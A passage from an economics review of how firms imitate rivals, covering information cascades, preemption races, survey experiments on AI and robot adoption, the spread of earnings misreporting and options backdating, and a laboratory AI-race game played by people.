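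The simulated firms did much worse when wrongly adopting the new technology cost more than wrongly rejecting it. The two mistakes were equally costly in the runs above. When wrongly adopting cost five times as much, the hundredth firm adopted in only 78.5% of runs, although adopting was the right choice. When it cost a hundred times as much, practically no firm ever adopted, because the first firm would have needed evidence that turns up less than once in two million draws, and later firms had no adopters to learn from. When the first ten firms faced the fivefold cost and only the rest faced the hundredfold cost, many of the later firms did adopt. Walden and Browne use this result to explain why sellers give away trial copies, since a few protected early adopters can persuade cautious firms that would never have moved first.

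All these models let firms see others' choices but not their results. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulates 1,000 firms that can also see how well their neighbours are doing. About 1% of the firms started with a digital technology whose average return was ten times the ordinary one. When firms copied a technology because it was common among their neighbours, typically still only about 1% had the digital one at the end. When they copied a technology because it was common among neighbours that were outperforming them, the digital one took off in nearly every run. This result depends heavily on the set-up. A typical firm switched only when about 70% of the neighbours it was watching had done so, which a firm following the crowd is almost certain not to see when 1% have adopted. The digital technology was also better, so copying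 outperformers led firms to the right choice. Outside a simulation, carrier A might be thriving because of its sorting depots, and a rival that copied its doorstep photographs would have copied the wrong thing.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In the best-known experiment on cascades, by Anderson and Holt (1997), players guessed which of two containers they were drawing from. One held two red balls and one green, and the other held two green and one red. Each player drew a ball in private, put it back and announced a guess to the group. The ball's color matched the majority color in its container two times in three. If the first two players called red and the third drew a green ball, the third should still have called red, because two red balls against one green make the mostly red container twice as likely. In most of the rounds where the earlier calls outweighed a player's own ball, players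 followed the calls, and some of those cascades settled on the wrong container.

The experiment shows that ordinary people can produce cascades when the model's conditions hold. It can't show how they reason, because in this design someone who simply likes to side with the majority usually makes the same choice as someone who calculates the odds.

Later evidence suggests that people follow others too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments, which gave enough rounds to estimate which choice would actually have paid best in each situation. When the best choice was to follow others against their own signal, players failed to do so more than half the time. They earned 53% of what they could have in these situations, which Weizsäcker notes is only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random. A player who weighed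 the evidence correctly would abandon a signal as soon as it was more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1.

In the parcel example, the odds that C's bad trial is misleading are only 1.31 to 1. If C behaves like the average player, it keeps its signatures, and no cascade starts with C. This lowers C's expected profit but helps every carrier that decides after it, because C's choice now reveals its trial result. People who trust their own evidence too much should therefore fall into cascades later than the theory predicts, and those cascades should rest on more information.

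Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also called *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argue that errors in Weizsäcker's estimates of the quality of the players' signals could make his test find irrational behaviour where there is none. He estimated that quality from the data, even though the experimenters had set it and told the players what it was. Their objection is to his test, and it doesn't show that people follow others as readily as the theory predicts.

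Managers may not stick to their own evidence as stubbornly as the players did. The players knew exactly how reliable their signals were and were paid only for being right. A manager who acts on the firm's own trial when every competitor has made the opposite choice risks blame that no player faced.

### Cascades outside the laboratory

Field researchers face common shocks and the reflection problem, and they also can't see what each adopter privately believed. *Herding and Software Adoption* (Zhao, Tian and Xue, 2020) names the last of these as the main difficulty, because a cascade by definition requires people to go against what they privately know. Field studies therefore look for indirect signs of cascades.

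Duan, Gu and Whinston (2009), in *Informational cascades and software adoption on the Internet*, looked for cascades in software downloads, where a ranking shows what earlier users chose. They found that downloads jumped or dropped sharply when a product's ranking changed, as they would if users were following the ranking. User reviews had no effect on downloads of the most popular product and a growing effect further down the ranking, as a cascade would produce, since people in one ignore other information. The results held after they controlled for word of mouth, the product's normal spread and *network effects*, the gains from using what others use.

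These controls can't show what users knew before they looked at the ranking. More people see a product that is higher in a list, and some of them will download it without inferring anything from its popularity. Reviews of the top product may not matter because most people have already heard of it. The users were also individuals choosing software, where a mistake wastes only a few minutes, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how firms behave.

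Evidence on firms is thinner. Walden and Browne's earlier paper, *Information Cascades in the Adoption of New Technology* (2002), tested the theory on the adoption of electronic commerce technologies and concluded that cascades play a large role. But the growth of the internet gave every firm a reason to adopt at around the same time, and that effect is very hard to separate from firms learning from one another.

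Managers sometimes copy other firms' technology choices even when they think those choices are inferior, as Tingling and Parent (2002) found in *Mimetic Isomorphism & Technology Evaluation*. A cascade doesn't explain this, because a carrier in a cascade believes, after weighing all its evidence, including its own bad trial, that dropping signatures will probably benefit it. A manager who still thinks the popular system is worse and buys it anyway wants something else, such as legitimacy or protection from blame.

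Adopters' later behavior is another indirect sign. In *Fool's Gold*, Rao, Greve and Davis (2001) studied which companies Wall Street analysts chose to write reports on. Analysts were more likely to start covering a company when other analysts had recently done so. Those who followed others tended to overestimate the company's future profits and were more likely than other analysts to drop it later.

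The withdrawals fit a cascade of perfectly rational analysts. In the parcel example, a carrier that follows the others despite a bad trial is right only 57% of the time, while one that joins them after a good trial is right 88% of the time, so those who copy against their own evidence should regret it more often. The overestimates don't fit as well. Rational followers allow for the chance that the crowd is wrong, so their forecasts shouldn't be too high on average. The analysts seem to have inferred too much from one another's choices, while the players in the laboratory inferred too little.

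Here too, copying may not explain everything. When a run of good results puts a company in the news, several analysts may start covering it within weeks of each other and all expect too much of it. They would then all be disappointed when results return to normal, even if none had noticed the others.

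## Adopting because a rival has adopted

In rival-triggered adoption, a rival's choice changes what a practice is worth to the firm, which does not happen in an informational cascade. The rival's adoption can raise or lower that value, and merely expecting it can lead a firm to adopt first.

### When a rival's move raises the gain

Let V(1, k) be a carrier's yearly profit if it leaves parcels unsigned and k of its rivals do too, and V(0, k) its profit if it still collects signatures. Its gain from adopting is

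G(k) = V(1, k) − V(0, k)

Adoption decisions are strategic complements if G rises with k and strategic substitutes if G falls with k. In the last section's example, each rival that dropped signatures raised G by £400,000, so the complementarity was strong.

A rival's move can hurt a firm without giving it more reason to adopt. Suppose A's cheaper deliveries cost B £200,000 a year whether or not B collects signatures. B is worse off, but G hasn't changed. If A has already won every retailer that cares mainly about price, B would gain less by dropping signatures than if it had moved first.

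### Racing to be first

Rivalry can speed up adoption even when a rival's adoption lowers the gain from adopting. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows how this can happen through preemption, which means adopting early so that a rival cannot be first.

Suppose that A and B are the only parcel carriers in a country, and that leaving parcels without a signature requires a camera system whose price falls every year. While only one carrier has the system, it earns an extra £0.8 million a year and the other loses £0.2 million a year. Once both have it, each earns £0.2 million a year more than if neither did. The system becomes obsolete in year 15, and we ignore interest to keep the sums simple.

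The second carrier to buy gains £0.4 million a year by catching up, since it goes from losing £0.2 million a year to earning £0.2 million. It therefore waits until the price is falling by less than £0.4 million a year, which happens in year 5, when the system costs £1.0 million. The table gives each carrier's total profit, depending on when the first one buys.

| Year the first carrier buys | Price (£m) | First carrier's total (£m) | Second carrier's total (£m) |
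|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If A could be certain of going first, it would buy in year 4 and make £1.2 million. B would then make only £0.8 million, so it would do better to buy a day before A. A knows this and plans to buy a day before that. Each carrier keeps choosing an earlier date as long as going first pays more than going second. The first purchase therefore happens in year 1, when going first and going second pay the same, three years earlier than A would have chosen. If both carriers had waited and bought together in year 6, when the price is £0.7 million, each would have made £1.1 million.

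The race happens only if a lead is valuable enough. If a lone adopter earned an extra £0.6 million a year instead of £0.8 million, going first would bring in at most £1.0 million. Neither carrier would then want to adopt before the other, and both could wait until year 6. Fudenberg and Tirole found that their model can produce either an early race or late joint adoption.

Preemption is easy to miss in data. A buys in year 1 and B in year 5, so a researcher looking for quick copying would see a four-year lag and might conclude that the carriers ignored each other. Estimating a reaction slope would not reveal preemption either, because A was reacting to a purchase B had not yet made.

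### Rank, stock and order effects

Karshenas and Stoneman (1993), in *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects*, built a statistical model that combines four theories of how technologies spread. Under a *rank effect*, firms differ in how much they would gain, and those with the most to gain adopt first as the price falls. For example, a large carrier can spread the cost of cameras over more parcels. This pattern can arise without any firm considering what the others do.

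Under a *stock effect*, the gain from adopting shrinks as more firms adopt. If five carriers have cut their costs and their prices, the sixth will earn little by doing the same. Under an *order effect*, the gain depends on a firm's place in the order of adoption, perhaps because early adopters hire the few engineers who know the system. Firms hurry to be early, and those that miss the early places lose interest. Under an *epidemic effect*, firms learn about a technology from those that already use it.

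A rival's adoption discourages followers through stock effects and, once the good positions are taken, through order effects. Rivalry can therefore show up in data as a negative peer effect, or as no peer effect if the firms discouraged by a rival's adoption offset those frightened into adopting.

Karshenas and Stoneman applied the model to computer-controlled machine tools in the British engineering industry. They found strong evidence of rank effects and learning, but little evidence of stock or order effects. This result is weak evidence against rivalry in general, because a firm selling machined parts across the country may barely notice when one competitor buys a new lathe. Later researchers also had trouble finding stock and order effects. *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects of Technology Adoption* (2009), a study of American banks that began covering customers' bounced cheques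 for a fee, describes earlier evidence of them as elusive but reports finding some.

### Cash machines, scanners and medical records

Banks and hospitals are better places to look for rivalry than engineering, because they compete locally and researchers can tell who competes with whom. Hannan and McDowell (1987), in *Rival Precedence and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption*, modelled the hazard rate of cash machine adoption among American banks. They found that a bank was more likely to install its first machine once a rival in its market had done so, whereas a stock effect would make adoption less likely. A common shock would produce the same pattern, for instance if a town was growing quickly and all its banks were short of tellers.

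Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, estimated a preemption game like the one above for hospitals buying MRI scanners, whose price was falling. Because the model includes what each hospital earns with and without a scanner, it can be used to estimate when hospitals would have bought if they had not been racing. Competition for patients led hospitals to buy earlier, but the wish to be first accounted for only a small part of this effect. These results depend on the model being right, since nobody observes hospitals that don't compete.

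Lin (2023) asked whether American hospitals' decisions to adopt electronic medical records are strategic complements or substitutes. Either is plausible. Hospitals can exchange files more easily if their neighbours also keep electronic records, but modern records may do less to attract patients to a hospital if every neighbour has them. As Cullen and colleagues describe the method, Lin used an instrument based on hospital chains. A chain's hospitals in other cities may influence whether its local hospital adopts, but they don't compete with that hospital's local rivals. The instrument fails if whatever influenced the chain, such as a new rule on medical records, also influenced those rivals.

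### Telling Italian firms about their competitors

The experiment on about 3,000 Italian firms avoids this problem. Cullen and colleagues ran it inside a Bank of Italy survey in the spring of 2025. They first asked firms what share of companies in their sector and size class already used robots or AI, and the guesses were 24.6 percentage points too low on average. They then gave a random half of the firms the figure from the previous year's survey. Afterward, all the firms said how many competitors they expected to be using these technologies by 2027, and whether they planned to use them too.

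Firms that had seen the figure expected 27.4% of competitors to be using the technologies, while the other firms expected 19.3%. The share planning to use robots rose from 37.6% to 44.3%, a 6.7-point difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Plans for predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and plans for generative AI fell by 0.2, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

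Dividing 6.7 by the 8.1-point rise in expectations gives a rough reaction slope of 0.83. Cullen and colleagues estimate 0.704, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 1.10. Their estimate also uses the fact that the figure shown to a firm should have shifted its expectations more if its guess had been further off.

The slope is harder to interpret than it looks because the question about competitors combined robots and AI. A firm that learned that most of its competitors used one or the other could not tell which. A food company might have assumed it meant robots, and an estate agent might have assumed it meant chatbots.

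The estimated slopes for AI were 0.020 and 0.066, but their margins of error reach about 0.5, so the experiment doesn't show that firms ignore their rivals' use of AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons the response may have been weaker. About half of the firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. Many of the firms using AI were only experimenting with it, so news that competitors had adopted it may have seemed less urgent.

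They also tried to separate rivalry from learning. A monopolist has no competitor to fear but can still learn from other firms, so they expected fear of rivals to matter less in markets that a few firms dominate. The slope was slightly higher in these markets (0.73 against 0.57), which they take as a sign that learning plays some part, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The reasoning is also doubtful, because a market with three large firms is not close to a monopoly, and each of the three may watch the other two more closely than any firm watches its rivals in a market of three hundred.

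### From 0.704 to six firms

Entering 0.704 in the formula for one adopter among six firms, derived earlier for the parcel carriers, gives

r = 0.704 / (5 − 4 × 0.704) ≈ 0.32

One firm's adoption would make each of the other five about 32 percentage points more likely to adopt, which adds up to 1.6 extra adoptions on average. About 14 of the 32 points come from responding directly to the first firm, and the other 18 come from the five responding to one another.

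This calculation needs several assumptions that the experiment doesn't support. The formula uses a single kind of adoption, while the 0.704 relates a firm's plans for robots to its competitors' use of robots or AI. It treats plans as adoptions. It gives every rival equal weight, though the survey's "competitors" were a whole class of firms, most of which a manager could not name. It also assumes that the response to an 8-point change in expectations carries over to a 20-point change, which is the change when one of five rivals adopts.

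Firms must also notice the rival's adoption and take it at face value. In the experiment, a firm's expectations moved by only about a third of a point for each point its guess was off. If firms discounted news of a real rival as heavily, the effective slope would be 0.24. The next table shows how much the 32 points change when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Slope | Rise for each of the other five firms |
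|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.704 | 32 points |
| Bottom of the margin of error | 0.31 | 8 points |
| Top of the margin of error | 1.10 | No meaningful answer (over 100 points) |
| Firms discount the news as they did in the experiment | 0.24 | 6 points |
| The first firm already had a 38% chance of adopting | 0.704 | 20 points |

Six firms that follow each other's every launch would probably discount the news less than Italian firms discounted a survey figure, so 6 points may be too low for them, but 32 points is only one value in a very wide range.

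### Domestic and foreign rivals

The European Central Bank ran a similar experiment in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve countries, and this one did find an effect on AI. In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. On average, firms underestimated the share by 14 percentage points for their own country and by 7 for the three large ones. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true figures for both.

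Firms that heard the figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. To separate the effects of the domestic and foreign figures, Baumann and colleagues used differences in how far firms had misjudged their own country and the three large ones. Each extra percentage point in the share of domestic firms that a company expected to invest in AI raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.570 points. The corresponding estimate for foreign firms was −0.224, which is not distinguishable from zero.

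One objection is that, for a German company, the "foreign" figure included German firms. But the pattern is almost the same in the nine countries outside the three, with a slope of 0.515 for domestic firms and −0.232 for foreign ones.

The 0.570 slope cannot go into the six-firm formula, although it looks comparable to the Italian 0.704, because it relates two different quantities. The domestic figure is the percentage of *firms* that invest anything in AI, while the response is the percentage of a firm's *budget* that goes to AI. If one of six firms starts investing in AI, the share of rivals investing rises by 20 points for each of the others, so each raises the AI share of its budget by 11 points. Applying the formula again requires knowing how those larger budgets change the share of firms investing, which the slope does not measure. If all five were already investing a little, that share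 would not change, and the chain would stop after one step.

Baumann and colleagues also estimated a version with matching units, in which the response was whether a firm planned to invest in AI at all. That slope was 0.544, with a margin of error from about −0.2 to 1.3, so the effect could be zero or very large. This largely reconciles the two experiments, since neither found reliable evidence that news about rivals brings new firms into AI. The European one found that such news makes firms plan to spend more, and the Italian one didn't measure planned spending.

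The two experiments give conflicting results on which firms respond most. In the European data, the domestic slope was higher in less concentrated markets (0.80 against 0.42), which Baumann and colleagues read as a sign of rivalry. The Italian estimates showed the opposite pattern. The 0.80 figure is also unreliable, because the information hardly separated domestic from foreign expectations among those firms. Neither experiment shows how much of its slope comes from fear of rivals and how much from learning.

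### What firms did afterwards

Few studies have followed firms long enough to see whether they adopted a technology. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) comes closest to doing so. The trial's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), describes a plan to divide about 6,000 German firms into three groups in June 2024. One group would read about studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, another would learn how many firms in its industry used AI, and the third would read nothing.

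Both kinds of information made firms more optimistic about AI's productivity. Among firms whose survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, those that had received information were more likely to have adopted AI a year later. This makes sense, since information has to reach someone who can act on it, but the result covers only part of the sample, so the effect across all firms must be weaker.

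News about competitors also led firms already using AI to cut their prices, perhaps because they learned that their lead was smaller than they had thought. Firms not yet using AI became more optimistic about their own business. Fear of falling behind should have made them more pessimistic, so they seem instead to have learned that a useful tool was within reach.

Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2024) studied actual use on a much larger scale in *Epidemic Effects in the Diffusion of Emerging Digital Technologies*. They trained a language model to recognise AI adopters from the text of more than a million company websites, and used the links between sites to map connections among over 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Firms with close ties to others that knew a lot about AI were more likely to use it, and adopters formed tight clusters that outsiders seldom joined. This pattern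 fits learning from partners better than fear of rivals, since companies rarely link to their competitors. It could also arise if firms already keen on AI seek each other out.

Bilgin, Faia and Ottaviano traced the spread of robots through a different network, the purchases and sales that Turkish firms report for value-added tax. Cullen and colleagues cite this paper as showing that adoption spreads between connected firms. Tax records are better evidence of business ties than website links because they record transactions, but a supplier and its customer are usually not rivals.

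*Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) gives more direct evidence on rivalry, using survey data on German firms from 2019 to 2025. Firms were more likely to adopt AI if they faced a threat of new competitors entering their market, short product life cycles or rapid technological change. The link between adoption and the threat of entry fits the preemption model, but these are correlations, and firms in fast-moving industries may have more uses for AI.

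Rivalry does not always have this effect. Abebe and co-authors (2025) randomly assigned two interventions to Ethiopian firms to test whether competition makes firms invest in management training. According to Cullen and colleagues, the firms did not feel threatened by competition. A rival's better management may be harder to see than its robots or lower prices, and slower to take customers away. If so, firms should respond less when rivals adopt practices that customers don't notice.

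### Plans, claims and conduct

The Italian and European slopes measure planned adoption. *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the registration of the Italian trial, includes a plan to ask some firms a year later whether they had actually adopted AI. *Innovation Across Borders*, the registration of the European trial, mentions a follow-up only as a possibility.

Firms' stated plans to adopt AI look generous next to what they expect of their competitors. Among Italian firms that saw no figures, 52% planned to use generative AI by 2027, yet on average they expected only 19% of competitors to be using AI or robots by then. In the European control group, about three-quarters of firms planned to invest at least some money in AI, but they expected only 24% of similar domestic firms to do so. Either firms badly underestimate their competitors, or they count their own vague intentions as plans.

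If all firms exaggerate their plans equally, comparing the two halves of a sample still gives the right answer. But if learning that rivals are ahead makes a firm exaggerate more, the estimated slopes are too high. Cullen and colleagues argue that this should have raised plans for both AI and robots, which did not happen. That is a fair argument against exaggeration out of politeness to the survey staff, but it does less to rule out managers who believe their own exaggerations.

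There is some evidence that competitive pressure makes companies exaggerate their investment in AI. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) measured the pressure on listed American companies by comparing each company's accumulated research spending with that of its rivals. It then ranked the companies by how much they discussed their past AI investment in annual reports or earnings calls, and by the share of their employees with AI skills. It counted a company as exaggerating if it ranked much higher on the first measure than on the second.

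A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure widened the gap between the two rankings by about 15% of a standard deviation. Pressure raised both talk and hiring, but talk rose more. The result held when Ju used only the pressure that came from other states' research tax credits, which reach a company's rivals but not the company itself. Another abstract of *Caught up in the AI rat race* reports that the effect disappeared where companies had strong reasons to keep their technology secret. It also reports that companies that overstated attracted more capital but ran less efficiently than those that reported accurately.

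Sociologists call this *decoupling*, adopting a practice in name while conduct stays largely the same. The measure may overstate how common decoupling is. A company that buys AI from a supplier needs few AI specialists, so it could describe its AI truthfully and still appear to exaggerate. Czarnitzki and colleagues report that about 70% of the firms using AI in Germany in 2023 bought it from suppliers.

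Exaggerated claims may also lead to real adoption. In both experiments, a number on a survey form changed firms' plans even though no competitor had done anything new. A false announcement could do the same if customers and rivals believed it.

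## How harmful practices spread

Suppose carrier A goes further and tells its drivers to sign for customers themselves. Its records then show that every parcel reached its owner, so a customer whose parcel disappears from the doorstep can't claim compensation. A saves £500,000 a year, and its customers bear the loss.

B will copy A only if it learns of the practice, gains from it, and gains more than the expected punishment. The gain can come from saving money or from keeping business that would otherwise go to A. The expected punishment is the chance of discovery multiplied by what B would then lose. If B expects a 15% chance of discovery and a £5 million penalty, the expected punishment is £750,000, and B does better to go on collecting real signatures unless it would gain more than that by copying A.

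Suppose A admits what its drivers did, corrects its records and pays no fine. B may decide that the penalty is really closer to £1 million, mostly in lost customers. B's expected punishment then falls to £150,000, and forging signatures becomes profitable. B has also learned from A's confession how the practice works and how little it costs. A £10 million fine for A would have discouraged B.

### Misreported profits

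Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, tested this idea on restatements, in which companies publicly correct accounts they have already published. They collected 2,376 restatements by American companies between 1997 and 2008, leaving out any that raised the company's profits. Rajgopal gave Columbia Magazine two examples of the tricks involved: counting revenue from a multi-year contract a year early, and failing to write down old, unsold stock.

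A restatement reveals when the misreporting began, which was on average 2.6 years before the company admitted it. Kedia and colleagues defined a company's peers as those in the same industry or metropolitan area. A company that began misreporting before a peer confessed may have faced the same pressures as the peer or heard about the method privately, so they used the number of such companies as a control. They counted a rise in the chance that companies would begin misreporting as copying only if it followed a peer's confession.

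Between 1997 and 1999, a company in an industry with many recent restatements (the 75th percentile) was 15% more likely to start misreporting than one in an industry with few (the 25th). Between 2000 and 2002, the difference was 11%. About 2.4% of companies started misreporting in an average year, so even the larger effect amounts to about one extra company in 290. Companies tended to copy the specific method, manipulating revenue after a peer had restated revenue, and expenses after a peer had restated expenses. Only restatements by large companies had a detectable effect.

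Kedia and colleagues found no sign of copying when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, took action against the restating company, or when the company's investors sued. They infer that managers learn the consequences of misreporting from a peer's restatement. Misreporting also spread within metropolitan areas, where most companies have little use for one another's accounting tricks but can still learn what happens to a company that admits misreporting.

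However, Kedia and colleagues also found that companies did not copy the accounting behind the most severe restatements, which are presumably the ones the SEC and investors' lawyers pursue. They compared restatements on one feature at a time, so managers may have been avoiding extreme tricks rather than punished ones. The SEC also pursued only 19 of the 110 companies that announced restatements in 2001, and with so few punished cases, the researchers could have missed a modest amount of copying.

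Kedia and colleagues could also see only the misreporting that companies eventually admitted. If a restatement prompts auditors to check the same account at similar companies, they will find more misreporting there even if it hasn't become more common. The researchers reply that managers would foresee this and misreport in a different way, which assumes a lot of foresight. Easier detection doesn't explain the effect of punishment as well, because an SEC case should also make auditors look harder and find more, yet fewer cases of misreporting turned up.

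Pressure from rivals can lead companies to misreport even when there is no misconduct to copy. Bratten, Payne and Thomas (2016) found in *Earnings Management* that when an industry's leader reported good news, the other companies relied more on accounting judgements that raise reported profits. Their managers probably expected investors to demand similar results.

After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and brought stricter auditing. Copying within industries seems to have weakened and stayed weak, and the steepest fall came before the Act, although the restatements from the 1990s come from a different source. Kedia and colleagues estimate a coefficient for copying of 13.3 in 1997–1999, 5.3 in 2000–2002, 2.7 in 2003–2005 and 3.1 in 2006–2008. They report that copying stopped in 2003–2005 and reappeared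 in 2006–2008, perhaps because fear of the new rules had worn off. Their estimates don't fit this account well, because the last two are almost equal and differ mainly in that the later one has a smaller margin of error.

### Backdated stock options

Companies copied the backdating of stock options while it was still secret, unlike misreporting, which they copied after others had publicly admitted to it. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant. If the shares cost $40 today and cost $30 three weeks ago, a company that records the earlier date as the grant date gives the executive a hidden gain of $10 a share at the shareholders' expense. According to *Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors* (2010), about 15% of grants to chief executives and 11% of grants to directors before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 were dated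 on a day with the lowest price of the month, compared with roughly 5% if the dates had been random.

Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009) thought it unlikely that so many companies had invented a secret practice independently, so they looked for a private channel through which it spread. In *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, they report that a company was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company that already did it. The increase was about a third of the average chance of starting. Sharing an auditor or a location with backdating companies also helped to explain who started. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?* reports that the odds that a company backdated were 53 to 88% higher if its law firm had another client that did, even after allowing for shared directors and location.

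The main rival explanation is that similar companies choose similar people. A board that wants to pay its executives generously may recruit directors from companies that already do, and pick obliging lawyers. The same explanation could account for the evidence on misreported profits. *Board interlocks and earnings management contagion* (Chiu, Teoh and Tian, 2013) found that companies were more likely to manipulate their profits if they shared a director with a company that did, and less likely if they shared one with a company that didn't. Directors may carry both good and bad habits between boards, or honest boards may prefer honest directors.

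Ordinary oversight did little to stop backdating. Bizjak and colleagues found little evidence that the size of a company's board, its independence, or the number of shares held by large institutions mattered. Companies were more likely to start backdating when their directors received options at the same time as executives, so some of the people who should have objected stood to gain.

From August 2002, American companies had to report executives' option grants within two business days. This removed most of the gain from backdating, because companies had little time to look back for a day when the share price was low. Punishment came later, in the scandal of 2006–2007, and it was uneven. Ertimur et al. (2012), in *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay*, found that directors on the pay committees of backdating companies lost shareholders' votes and often their seats. The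 same directors suffered no similar penalty on the boards of companies that hadn't backdated, although directors may have carried the practice from board to board.

### Customers who want leniency

In New York State, private garages and other licensed businesses test cars' exhaust emissions. A driver whose car fails faces a repair bill and may go elsewhere for future tests, servicing and repairs, so the business can lose years of work. Passing a car that should fail pleases the driver but exposes other people to its pollution.

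Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these stations and found that stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each extra competitor, up to the sixth, added to this effect, but by less than the one before. Stations with more competitors were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

Bennett and colleagues use a change in the test to argue that cleaner cars don't explain the higher pass rates in places with many stations. In 2004 the state began testing cars from the 1996 model year onwards by reading their onboard computers. Older cars still went through a tailpipe test, which mechanics can manipulate by making temporary adjustments or testing a different car. Competition raised pass rates significantly more for the cars whose results were easier to manipulate, as it would if stations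 were cheating. Honest effort could also produce some of this pattern, if stations short of customers take more care to tune old cars before testing them.

The result shows that stations respond to competition, but it doesn't show that they copy each other, because Bennett and colleagues counted a station's rivals without measuring how lenient they were. A station may start cheating before any rival does because it expects them to, much as a carrier may buy cameras early to get ahead of its competitors. New stations, which had few regular customers and poor odds of survival, were more likely than established ones to become lenient under competition. Stations whose customers were less likely to leave responded less to rivals.

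Newcomers also put pressure on American mortgage lenders before the 2008 financial crisis. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, studied more than 50 million loan applications in 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. They measured lending standards by the share of applications refused and the size of loans relative to borrowers' incomes, adjusting for changes in who applied. Refusal rates fell more in areas with more lenders, and established lenders lowered their standards when new ones arrived. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues write that competition "forced" established lenders to do so, since the newcomers could often borrow more cheaply.

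New lenders, however, would have been drawn to areas where house prices were rising, and rising prices make any loan look safer because the lender can sell the house if the borrower defaults. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues controlled for house prices and local incomes, but their instrument addresses reverse causation only for growth in loan applications, not for the arrival of competitors. The abstract of the journal version, *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (2012), emphasises demand for credit. The evidence on new lenders is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence on emissions tests.

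Two features of the mortgage market made lax lending attractive. First, lenders could sell their loans to investors, who then bore the risk of default. A 2008 version of the work by Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that standards fell further where lenders sold more of their loans. Second, late payments rose most in the areas where applications had grown fastest, but only afterwards, too late to discourage anyone during the boom.

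Harmful practices therefore don't have to start with admired firms. Companies learning about the consequences of misreporting followed large peers, as the Japanese drink makers did when entering a new category. Where the pressure came from losing customers, small or new competitors could start the spread because they had the least to lose.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Researchers have more control in a laboratory game than in the field. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched strangers online in pairs and told them to act as companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The table shows the points a player earned in each round.

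| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers always kept their points.

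These rules create strong pressure to race. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player takes the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, while the other gets about 9. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again, but each can expect only about 7.

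At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than if both always choose Safe. In every group, players who choose Unsafe risk only their own winnings, so the choice differs from a practice that endangers other people.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it about 56% of the time. They also expected people who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, but found no such link. They later added a group with a 10% maximum risk, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant, but this group took part months after the others and contained a much larger share of South Africans, so risk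 may not be the only reason for it.

After these failures, they explored what else predicted people's choices. Their main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if an opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (coefficients of 0.607 and 0.640, depending on whether the analysis included the player's first move). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

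The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. In simpler versions, the odds are about 2.3 to 2.4 times as high. In the model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which accounts for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, they are only 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Random matching rules out the possibility that similar people sought each other out, but some of the reflection problem remains. If a cautious player copies a reckless opponent who then keeps choosing Unsafe, the reckless player will appear to be copying the cautious one. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their estimates aren't causal. They could measure the causal effect by pairing people with a computer that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random.

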